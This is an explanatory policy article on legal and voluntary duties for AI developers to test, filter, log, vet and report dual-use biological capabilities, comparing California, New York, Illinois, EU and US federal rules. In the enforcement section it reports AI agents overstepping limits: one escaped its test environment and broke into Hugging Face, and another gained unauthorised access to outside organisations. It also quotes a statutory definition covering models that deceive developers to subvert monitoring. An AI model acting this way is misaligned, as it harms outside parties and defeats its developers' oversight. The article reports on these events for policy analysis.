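# Reporting and monitoring duties for dual-use biological capabilities in commercial AI models

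## What the duties cover and why biology is hard to regulate

General-purpose AI models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT can summarise biological research, help plan an experiment and suggest why it failed. Most of this help serves medicine or basic science, but some of it could also help a person make a weapon from a pathogen or a toxin. An ability with both uses is called a dual-use biological capability. Governments and companies have developed duties for developers to test their models for such capabilities, filter prompts and answers, keep records of use, check who their users are, and report problems to an authority. Several US states and the European Union now require some of these measures by law, developers take others voluntarily, and some are still proposals.

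Most of the laws and company policies place biological weapons under the category CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Uplift, another recurring term, means how much more a person can do with a model than with other available resources, such as a library or a search engine. The duties belong mainly to biosecurity, which *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) defines as preventing the deliberate or unauthorised creation, acquisition or release of harmful biological agents. Accidents in legitimate laboratories fall under biosafety.

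### How a model reaches its users

A developer usually sells access to a trained model and keeps its weights (the learned numbers that make it up) on servers that the developer or a partner controls. Customers can buy access through a cloud company or directly from the developer, using either its chat application or a platform that lets other firms' software send prompts to the model. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a list of the models to which the company applies extra safeguards, shows Claude Fable 5.2 available through five channels: Anthropic's own applications, its developer platform, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. A business customer, such as a drug company or a hospital software firm, builds a product on one of these channels, and the product's end users type the questions.

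Neumann and Singh (2026) point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each party in such a chain typically sees and controls only the part it manages. Usually nobody can observe the whole chain.

| Party | What it controls | What it can do about misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, weights, the model's trained refusals | Test before release; filter, log and vet on its own channels; report |
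| Cloud platform | The servers that run the model, customer accounts | Store and scan traffic, review flagged prompts, suspend accounts |
| Business customer | Its own product and user accounts | Add filters, keep logs, identify users, follow up flags |
| End user | The prompt and the purpose behind it | Supply credentials |

A party with a duty may therefore lack the information needed to fulfill it. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, hosts other companies' models on its Bedrock platform. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores any prompts and answers it retains on its own systems and does not share them with those companies. For some Anthropic models, AWS staff may read traffic flagged by a classifier, a separate AI model that checks prompts or answers for prohibited content and flags or blocks it. AWS also holds the business customer responsible for what its end users type.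 Google Cloud likewise monitors the use of Anthropic's models on its platform to enforce Anthropic's terms.

The information can also go to the developer's business customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, an announcement from autumn 2026, describes an arrangement in which a business customer may keep the logs in its own cloud account. Anthropic's automated systems look for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological capabilities, and send the flags to the customer's own staff, so no Anthropic employee needs to look at them. A duty to report suspicious use would miss much of the activity under this arrangement if it applied only to the developer and covered only what its employees had seen.

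The same division complicates testing. One model may have different safeguards on different platforms and for different classes of customer. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research institute GovAI, therefore recommends that developers report on the safeguards of each major deployment rather than once per model. NIST, the US standards agency, moved in a similar direction with its 2025 draft guidance on misuse risk, which kept developers as the main audience but added material for others in the AI supply chain.

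These duties assume that someone still controls access to the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run them outside the developer's control. Chan and colleagues argue that once a developer has released the weights, it can no longer enforce monitoring, screen outputs or withdraw access. Many biological AI tools, which developers train mainly on protein or DNA sequences rather than general text, are open-weight. How much the duties can cover depends partly on how many capable tools are already outside them, and the evidence for that number comes from surveys of the available tools.

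### Dual use and the missing intent

To keep vaccines working, researchers study the changes that stop antibodies from recognising a virus. Their results help vaccine makers prepare for new strains, but they also describe how a virus evades immunity, and there is no harmless version of the finding that vaccine makers could use instead.

Dealing with this problem by keeping models ignorant would therefore also make them less useful. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, considers removing dangerous material from training data. It notes that knowledge of sequences and pathogens helps a model assist with vaccines and the study of disease, but could also help someone modify a dangerous pathogen. Removing this knowledge weakens a model's ability to help with either. The lost benefits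 could be large. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* lists faster drug discovery, better design of mRNA medicines and individualised cell therapies among the civilian benefits at stake.

The wording of a request is also weak evidence of whether answering it would do harm. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. An immunology student, a vaccine designer or someone with bad intentions could ask this in the same words. Whether an answer does harm depends on who asked and why, which a safety system cannot reliably determine from the text alone. It may therefore refuse a scientist or help someone who intends harm. Users can explain their purpose, but the explanation is also unverified.

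Monitoring users over time helps somewhat, because someone who gathers information for a weapon over weeks may leave a pattern even if no single prompt would trigger a filter. The Frontier Model Forum makes this argument for monitoring over time, and Anthropic gives it as its reason for storing traffic to its most capable models. But a research group that has worked on one pathogen for years also asks persistent and specialised questions. The Forum concedes that it is hard to define a suspicious pattern without flagging benign research or intruding on users' privacy.

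A law that attaches duties to a capability threshold also has to draw a line where there may be no clear boundary. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, an essay from SecureBio, a group that measures the biological abilities of AI models, compares biology with hacking. A model can find a software flaw, write the code to exploit it and act on the result without leaving the digital world, but in biology a person has to obtain materials and do physical work. SecureBio therefore expects a continuous range of uplift, with no sharp boundary at which a model becomes dangerous.

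The physical step is a protection because, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes, a biological design from an AI model may not work, and nobody can know until someone has made and tested it. It also means that the decisive events happen in a laboratory, so the developer can see a conversation with its model but usually not whether anything came of it.

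Regulators of AI and biology have no record of harm comparable to aviation's crash counts, and they want to prevent the incidents that would create one. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI rejects waiting for a biological attack before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. The company also admits that its assessments rest on hard-to-test assumptions about how someone would get from a model's help to a weapon. Most of the evidence for or against a given duty is therefore indirect.

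### The novice and the expert

Company policies distinguish two risks. A model could help someone with little training reproduce a weapon that experts already know how to make, or it could help a skilled team make something new and worse.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for how developers should report their tests, includes a worked example of the novice case. The example involves a small group with at most an undergraduate degree in a scientific or technical subject and about $15,000, trying to make one of the agents that the US government controls most tightly. It assumes that specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier for many such people, so the test is whether a model gives doctoral-level advice on technique in a form that a beginner can use. Stating this reasoning openly lets critics challenge it. If technique is not the main barrier, a developer could run the test perfectly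 and still learn little about the danger.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a comparison of company policies, finds that Anthropic and OpenAI each have a lower and an upper threshold. The lower one covers significant help to people with some technical training who pursue known weapons. Anthropic's upper threshold covers help to actors such as expert-backed teams, with potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19. OpenAI's covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can do the whole job without human intervention. The wording leaves a lot to judgment because "significantly help" is a matter of degree, and the comparison notes that Anthropic no longer specifies in advance which test results would show that a model has crossed a threshold.

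Which risk deserves priority depends partly on the time horizon. In June 2025 OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that the company worried more about the replication of threats experts already know well than about wholly new ones. The Belfer Center also considers lower barriers for inexperienced people the most immediate risk, but regards AI-assisted pathogen design as having the gravest long-term consequences. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink, who linked the two risks to different technologies. He said that language models remove barriers to access, while biological design tools extend what sophisticated actors can do, and that together they could "raise the ceiling of harm" and make such abilities widely available.

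The distinction matters for regulation because a safeguard that works against novices can fail against experts. OpenAI trains its models by default to answer the general public's dual-use questions with high-level insight and to withhold the detail a novice would need. That is sensible for novices, but an expert can often supply the detail and may want only the insight, which the policy deliberately leaves available. Credential checks have a similar gap because they turn away amateurs but admit trained scientists, including the rare one who means harm. Chan and colleagues warn that insiders can get around verification and monitoring. Safeguards aimed at experts can also miss risks from novices. For example, a test that looks only for novel designs would not flag a model that excels at explaining old techniques.

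It is also unclear how long the two cases will remain distinct. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) considers what happens when AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with other software, operate specialist biological tools. The combination may have capabilities that do not appear when developers evaluate the agent and the tool separately. If an agent can run a tool for a novice who could not have run it alone, the novice can do some of what an expert can. Chan and colleagues would have evaluators report uplift separately for each kind of user, from lone amateurs to state programmes. They argue that a well-funded group may gain less in relative terms but do more with a modest gain.

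### Five possible duties

The other duties depend on testing before release, because a developer that does not know what its model can do has no basis for deciding how strictly to filter it or whom to give access. The evidence comes from sets of questions, controlled comparisons of people working with and without a model, and red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model or defeat its safeguards. These methods do not all measure the same thing. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) separates what is tested (the bare model, a configured system, the safeguards, or the performance of people who have AI access) from the conclusions the findings can support. A high score on written questions is evidence about the model, but only weak evidence about what a person could do in a laboratory with its help.

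Filtering is meant to stop dangerous help when someone asks for it. Classifiers do most of the filtering, alongside refusals trained into the model. Trials of safeguards show how well filtering works, provided they count both the dangerous answers that get through and the harmless questions that are blocked. Heidecke told Axios that even 99% accuracy would not be enough and that the task required near perfection. A filter strict enough to approach that standard will probably refuse many legitimate biologists, which is why GovAI wants developers to also publish error rates on benign prompts.

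Query logging means keeping prompts and answers for a set time so that staff or software can detect or investigate misuse. The logs provide a longer record than is available to a filter that checks one exchange at a time. Logging conflicts with zero data retention, a contract under which the provider does not store a customer's prompts and answers after processing. Banks, hospitals and law firms have reasons to want such contracts. The terms on which companies sell access are the best evidence of what they store and who may read it, but only observation of real use can provide evidence of whether the logs have ever caught misuse.

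Vetting is meant to supply context that the text of a query leaves out. In a trusted access programme, the developer gives vetted users a more capable or less restricted model, so that a virologist with a verified affiliation need not contend with filters designed for unvetted users. Here too, the main evidence is the terms of access, which show who may apply and what the developer checks but cannot show whether the checks keep the wrong people out. The Frontier Model Forum's list of weaknesses in identity checks includes stolen identities, as well as friction and loss of privacy for legitimate users.

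Reporting gives information to someone with powers that the company lacks. A developer can close a user's account, but it cannot search a laboratory or warn the other firms the user may turn to next. Legal texts determine what triggers a report and who receives it. Companies have already found suspect cases by observing real use, and these cases indicate what the reports might contain. The right recipient is not always obvious. When AWS detects apparent child sexual abuse material on its platform, it may file a report with a national centre that exists to receive such material. For other suspected breaches of its terms, AWS describes only questioning the customer and, if the answers are unsatisfactory, suspension. OpenAI has said that it may notify law enforcement of biological misuse in egregious cases, which leaves the company to decide which cases are egregious.

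## State and European laws on testing and incident reporting

Legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union no longer leave some of these decisions to developers. California was the first of the states to act, with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI laws, reproduces the statute. New York then rewrote its own law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, to match. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which passed the state's House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, treats the three laws as versions of one template. Dougherty (2026)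 reported for Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers estimate the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market.

Articles 51 and 55 of the EU's AI Act deal specifically with the most capable general-purpose models. In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice that explains how developers of those models can meet their duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

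| Law | Scope | In force | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Same as New York |
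| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 55 | Models presumed to pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations; no revenue threshold | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In December 2026, then, California's is the only one of the three state laws that binds anyone.

### Which developers the laws cover

Under the state laws, a frontier developer is one that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. The model must also have broad training data and many possible uses. A frontier developer is "large" if its corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The New York law exempts universities in the state for their academic research and applies only to models with some link to New York. Morrison Foerster's *New York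 Amends the RAISE Act* notes that SB 53 has no explicit territorial limit, so it may reach developers outside California.

Article 51 of the AI Act sets its presumption at a tenth of the states' compute figure. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model that falls below it, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. Compute is a convenient trigger because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, but it is only a rough guide to biological ability, which also depends on the training data. The Commission could therefore designate a model trained with modest compute but unusually good biological data, whereas the state laws have no such route. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need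 further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, with its first report due by 1 January 2027.

Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must publish a basic report on each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, but the main civil-penalty clauses of all three laws apply only to large frontier developers. State penalties are small even for large companies. A developer with $10 billion in worldwide turnover could face a European fine of up to $300 million, a hundred times the highest state penalty for a single violation.

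### How the laws define biological risk

None of these laws has a separate regime for biology. The three state laws cover it under "catastrophic risk", which they all define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of three ways. The relevant one here is giving "expert-level assistance" with making or releasing a CBRN weapon. The other two are carrying out crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and escaping the control of its developer or user.

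For a biological weapon, the casualty threshold will probably matter more than the property damage threshold, because an epidemic destroys little property. Its main costs are illness and lost output, which may not count as property damage at all. The laws also exclude falls in the value of shares. A poisoning that injured 20 people would apparently fall below both thresholds, however much a model had helped.

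"Expert-level" describes the help, not the recipient, so the phrase seems to cover both risks that company policies distinguish. It would apply to a model that gave a beginner doctoral-level advice on technique and to one that helped a trained virologist. It is less clear how far the definition covers patiently explaining basic methods, which may be what some beginners need most.

The statutes also exclude risks arising from information that is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. Most of the biological information in a model comes from published work, so a developer could argue that nearly every fact in a dangerous answer was already available. The counterargument is that a model can select the relevant facts, fit them to one person's situation and explain why an attempt failed, which no library does in a similar form. The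 statutes give no method for deciding whether a model provides uplift beyond public sources.

European law sets no casualty threshold. The AI Act defines systemic risk broadly, in terms of significant effects on matters such as public health and safety that can spread at scale, and its preamble mentions CBRN risks. The Code makes CBRN one of four risks that every signatory must assess, and describes it as the risk of enabling attacks or accidents, including by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increasing the harm they could do. A signatory must therefore consider accidents and attacks of any size, although the word "significantly" gives it as much room for judgment as company policies do.

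### What developers must publish and file

The state laws require a large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework that sets out its protocols for assessing, managing and reducing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the company considers a capability dangerous, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The company must review the framework at least once a year.

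Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model, no later than the model's release. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Illinois requires these summaries to be machine-readable. A developer can put all this in the system card that it would probably publish anyway.

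The state laws therefore require testing only indirectly. A company must describe how it assesses its models, do what it has described, and summarise what it found, but the laws do not prescribe a method of testing for biological capability or a result that must be reached before release. Article 55 of the AI Act directly requires developers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming), and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Code adds conditions for how signatories carry out those evaluations.

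The two systems also differ in who sees the results. In California, companies publish their frameworks and transparency reports on a public website, and no official has to approve them. A company may redact trade secrets or material that would endanger public safety, provided it describes and justifies the redaction and keeps the full version for five years. Signatories of the European Code send their framework and a detailed report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, while the public may see only a summary. The European arrangement has some advantage for biology, because the details an expert needs to judge a test often should not be published.

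Some filings in the states are confidential too. Large developers must send state officials summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. This requirement covers unreleased models. New York and Illinois also require a disclosure statement that identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in either state without one, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

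### How a company's promise becomes binding

Developers were publishing safety frameworks before any of these laws existed, but they could ignore or rewrite them with no legal consequence beyond the general law on misleading the public. SB 53 requires large developers to write, implement, "comply with" and publish their frameworks, and makes failure to comply a violation in itself. New York and Illinois have the same requirement.

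Suppose a company's framework promises that a classifier will screen every answer its most capable model gives on biology, and an engineer switches the classifier off on one cloud platform because it slows the service. The California attorney general could sue for up to $1 million because the company has broken its own framework, even though no state law required the classifier. If the company went on claiming that it screened every answer, it might commit a further violation, because the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. A promise to keep logs or to check users' credentials would become enforceable in the same way.

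However, someone outside the engineering team has to find out about a violation. The attorney general has no routine access to a developer's systems, and users cannot easily tell whether a filter is running, so the most likely source is an employee. California and Illinois protect staff who work on these risks when they report a violation to the authorities, and require large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The amended RAISE Act has neither provision.

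Making promises binding in this way gives companies a reason to promise less. A company whose framework commits it to screening all biology answers faces liability each time the screening fails, but it would face almost none for promising "appropriate safeguards", because a breach of that promise is hard to prove. The statutes do little to stop companies from choosing the vaguer wording. SB 53 requires a description of how the company "approaches" each of the ten subjects, and a general description may be enough. A company can also weaken a promise later without anyone's consent, though it must publish the changed framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

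It is hard to know how strong this incentive is in practice. It could explain why Anthropic has moved away from naming decisive test results in advance, but a company might also do this because fixed tests go out of date quickly, and there is no evidence that SB 53 was the cause. Companies also have a reason to include detail, because business customers and researchers read these documents and a conspicuously thin one would attract criticism.

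New York's wording is somewhat stricter because a framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, so the attorney general could argue that a vague framework doesn't comply. European law goes further, because developers must mitigate systemic risk regardless of what they have promised. A signatory of the Code also commits to releasing a model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, and the AI Office can question that judgment. A developer that wrote a vague framework to limit its legal exposure in California could therefore fall short of European requirements with the same document.

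### What the Illinois audit checks

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of whether large frontier developers keep their promises. Each company must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the company can insist that auditors read them on its premises and take no notes away. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

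Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as covering compliance with the Act's requirements, but the statute limits it to compliance with "this Section", meaning Section 10. That section contains the framework, the transparency reports, the internal-use summaries and the ban on misleading statements. Incident reporting is in Section 15, so an auditor could give a company a clean report without checking whether it had failed to notify the state of an incident. Section 17 lets developers comply by following an equivalent federal law, but only if that law requires audits of both risk assessment and "critical safety incident reporting". This suggests that the drafters may have meant the Illinois audit to cover both, though Section 10 does not provide for it.

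The audit could still be useful within its scope. Section 10 includes the duty to comply with the framework, so an auditor would have to check whether a promised biology classifier was running. In the report, the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority.

The statute does not require the auditor to judge the framework's quality, repeat the biological tests, try to defeat the filters or assess whether the thresholds are sensible. A company that made only weak commitments would pass if it kept them. The audit may even strengthen the incentive to be vague, since precise commitments give an auditor more deviations to find.

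Qualified auditors may also be scarce. Latham & Watkins expects that financial auditors will often lack knowledge of AI safety, while AI safety specialists will lack auditing experience or sufficient independence. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits only from 2030, to give an auditing industry time to grow, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. The enacted law does not require audits.

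### Which incidents developers must report

All three states define a critical safety incident in nearly identical words. It is any of the following:

- "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", if this "results in death or bodily injury";
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
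- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

When someone misuses a model to try to make a biological weapon, the relevant item on the list is nearly always harm from a catastrophic risk. The harm must already have happened, and on the most natural reading it must also meet the threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. The text gives little support for the alternative reading that any harm from such a risk is enough, even if fewer people suffer than the developer might have foreseen. An attempt that the company detects and stops is not on the list.

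The AI Act's serious incident has a much lower threshold. Article 3 defines it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health";
- "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure";
- "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights";
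- "serious harm to property or the environment".

Under the European definition, one death is enough to make an incident reportable, even if the model caused it only indirectly. If someone used a model's advice to poison three people with a toxin, the developer would probably have to report it in Europe but probably not in California. However, the European definition is also based on harm that has occurred, so neither system clearly covers a foiled attempt.

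Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code sets deadlines for these reports that vary with the type of harm. It also adds serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition of a serious incident does not list separately.

| Rule | Event | First report due | Clock starts | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
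| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief, that it occurred | Office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Facts supporting a reasonable belief that it occurred | State emergency management agency and attorney general |
| All three states | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Discovery of the risk | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
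| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Awareness of the model's involvement | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | Same | Same |
| EU Code | Death of a person | 10 days | Same | Same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Same | Same |

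The European deadlines are poorly ordered for biological incidents. A signatory has two days to report a disabled power grid but ten to report a death, and the first ten days of an infectious disease outbreak may matter most. New York and Illinois require faster reporting, provided the event is large enough to count. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents, although it seems the provision best suited to an emergency. A developer that learned on Monday of a credible plan to release a pathogen on Friday could call the police, but would have no duty under this rule because no harm would yet have resulted.

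Each of these reporting deadlines depends on what the developer knows. The state laws penalize a failure to report an incident but do not specify how hard a company must look for one. A developer that stores no prompts for a given customer may never connect its model with an outbreak. A cloud platform or business customer that holds the relevant logs has no reporting duty under the state laws unless it trains frontier models itself. However, each state must set up a channel for any member of the public to report an incident.

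All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so the public will learn little about individual cases. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary beginning in 2027, New York's office in 2028 and the Illinois agency in 2029. After their first report, European signatories must update the AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved and submit a final report within 60 days of its resolution. They must also describe any pattern in their monitoring that may be connected to the incident, such as earlier near misses.

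### Filters, logs and user checks in the texts

SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 do not mention classifiers, query logs or the vetting of users. The closest requirement is that a framework describe how the company applies "mitigations" and identifies incidents. The only records a developer must keep are its own documents, such as unredacted frameworks and, in Illinois, audit reports. A company could comply with all three laws while storing no prompts and selling access to users it has not vetted, as long as it had not committed to do otherwise in its framework.

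Article 55 of the AI Act mentions adversarial testing but not filtering, vetted access, or logging. The Code lists filtering a model's inputs and outputs and limiting early access to vetted users as examples of safeguards, and logging that protects users' privacy as an example of monitoring after release. A signatory must adopt safeguards adequate to the risk and do some monitoring after release, but it may choose other methods. In practice, unlike under the state laws, a signatory without filters or logs should expect the AI Office to ask what it does instead.

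### European enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models and evaluate them, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that it can restrict a model's availability. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when these powers began.

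The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such developers, describes the Office's supervision before that date as very cooperative. In the requests, the Office now assumes that companies have prepared their documentation and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. It also asked developers of models with systemic risk about Article 55.

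The first disputed cases concern hacking rather than biology. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. Senior Commission officials responded that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

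In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that report, the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and sent the companies requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests addressed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Enforcement thus already covers monitoring of use, though neither the Act nor the Code prescribes a method for it.

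Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act's rules for models on the European market also cover a model that escapes from a developer's test environment. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The answer matters for biology too, because companies run their most capable models internally before anyone else can use them. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that formal proceedings could open that month.

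### Whether the choice of methods should stay with companies

Legislators had reasons not to name particular safeguards. Statutes are slow to change, so a law requiring today's classifiers could force companies to keep them after better safeguards appeared. A single rule would also fit the different channels badly, since query logging that is reasonable for an anonymous chat account may be unlawful or pointless for a hospital whose own staff review its flags. Attackers would also learn what to expect from a detailed public standard for biological filters. California's legislature also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and noted that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily.

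The objection is that companies decide how strict their own safeguards should be, even when they have commercial reasons to relax them. A strict biology filter annoys paying scientists and may send them to a competitor, while most of the harm from a weak one would fall on people who never used the model. Disclosure corrects this only if readers can compare what companies disclose, but each company's framework has its own thresholds and tests. California's legislators found that not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently, yet SB 53 sets no minimum for the safeguards. Regulators also cannot rely on learning from mistakes in the usual way, because the events that trigger a state report are disasters.

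These arguments seem to make a fairly strong case for letting companies choose their own filters, but a much weaker one for letting them decide whether to report how often those filters miss dangerous requests or block harmless ones, since that information stays meaningful when the technology changes. New York's RAISE Act lets the state's new office consider additional reporting or publication duties that would serve safety and transparency, so the office could perhaps ask every large developer for error rates without requiring a particular filter.

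## Federal rules tried and proposed in the United States

The federal government imposed a reporting duty before any state did. President Biden created it by executive order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Congress has not replaced it. On 16 November 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that Congress had enacted no law giving broad authority to regulate AI, in biology or elsewhere. Since the revocation, the executive branch has set up a voluntary scheme on hacking and has used export controls to force two models off the market. Members of Congress have drafted bills, and at least one AI company has published a proposal.

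### The 2023 order and the reporting rule

The reporting duties in the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general models that did well, or could easily be modified to do well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The order's first example was a model that substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts to make or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such help.

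Companies developing these models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the model weights and who held them. They also had to report the results of red-teaming and what they had done in response. Until NIST wrote guidance on testing, this included any red-teaming on whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire and use biological weapons. The duty was to disclose results, so a developer that had never tested for biological risk would have had little to report. The order did not set any test result that would require a company to withhold a model.

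Commerce was to define which models had to be reported. In the meantime, the order covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold the states later adopted. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousandth as much. Biological AI tools are usually much smaller than chatbots, so the general threshold would have missed nearly all of them. The lower threshold also covered models outside the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which required broad training data and at least tens of billions of parameters. None of the three state laws sets a separate threshold for biological models.

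The order came closest to vetting when it told the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring foreign resellers of US cloud services to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The checks were meant to stop malicious hacking, and they would have applied to people renting computers, not to people querying a model.

Commerce began with a mandatory survey of developers in January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule, which the Federal Register (2024) published. The procedure had several steps:

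1. Each quarter, a company would notify Commerce of any training run above 10²⁶ operations that it had conducted or planned for the next six months.
2. Commerce would send questions, which had to cover red-team results and the safeguards adopted in response.
3. The company would have 30 days to answer, then 14 days to complete a deficient answer and seven to clarify one.
4. After its last such training run, the company would keep confirming for seven quarters that it had nothing new to report.

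Commerce expected the rule to cover zero to 15 companies and take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about eight weeks of one employee's time per company each year, which seems a small burden for firms that can afford such training runs.

The proposed rule left the biological sequence models to "a separate survey", so the part of the order most specific to biology was the furthest from having a working procedure. The rule also rested on the Defense Production Act, a law meant to keep US industry ready to supply the military. Commerce cited its power under the Act to collect information from companies. It is unclear whether that power would have let Commerce stop a release.

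Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule. Commerce treats answers to such surveys as confidential, so outsiders cannot judge whether the 2024 survey gave officials any information about biological risk that the companies had not already published.

### The voluntary scheme of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave several agencies 60 days to design a framework under which developers could let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

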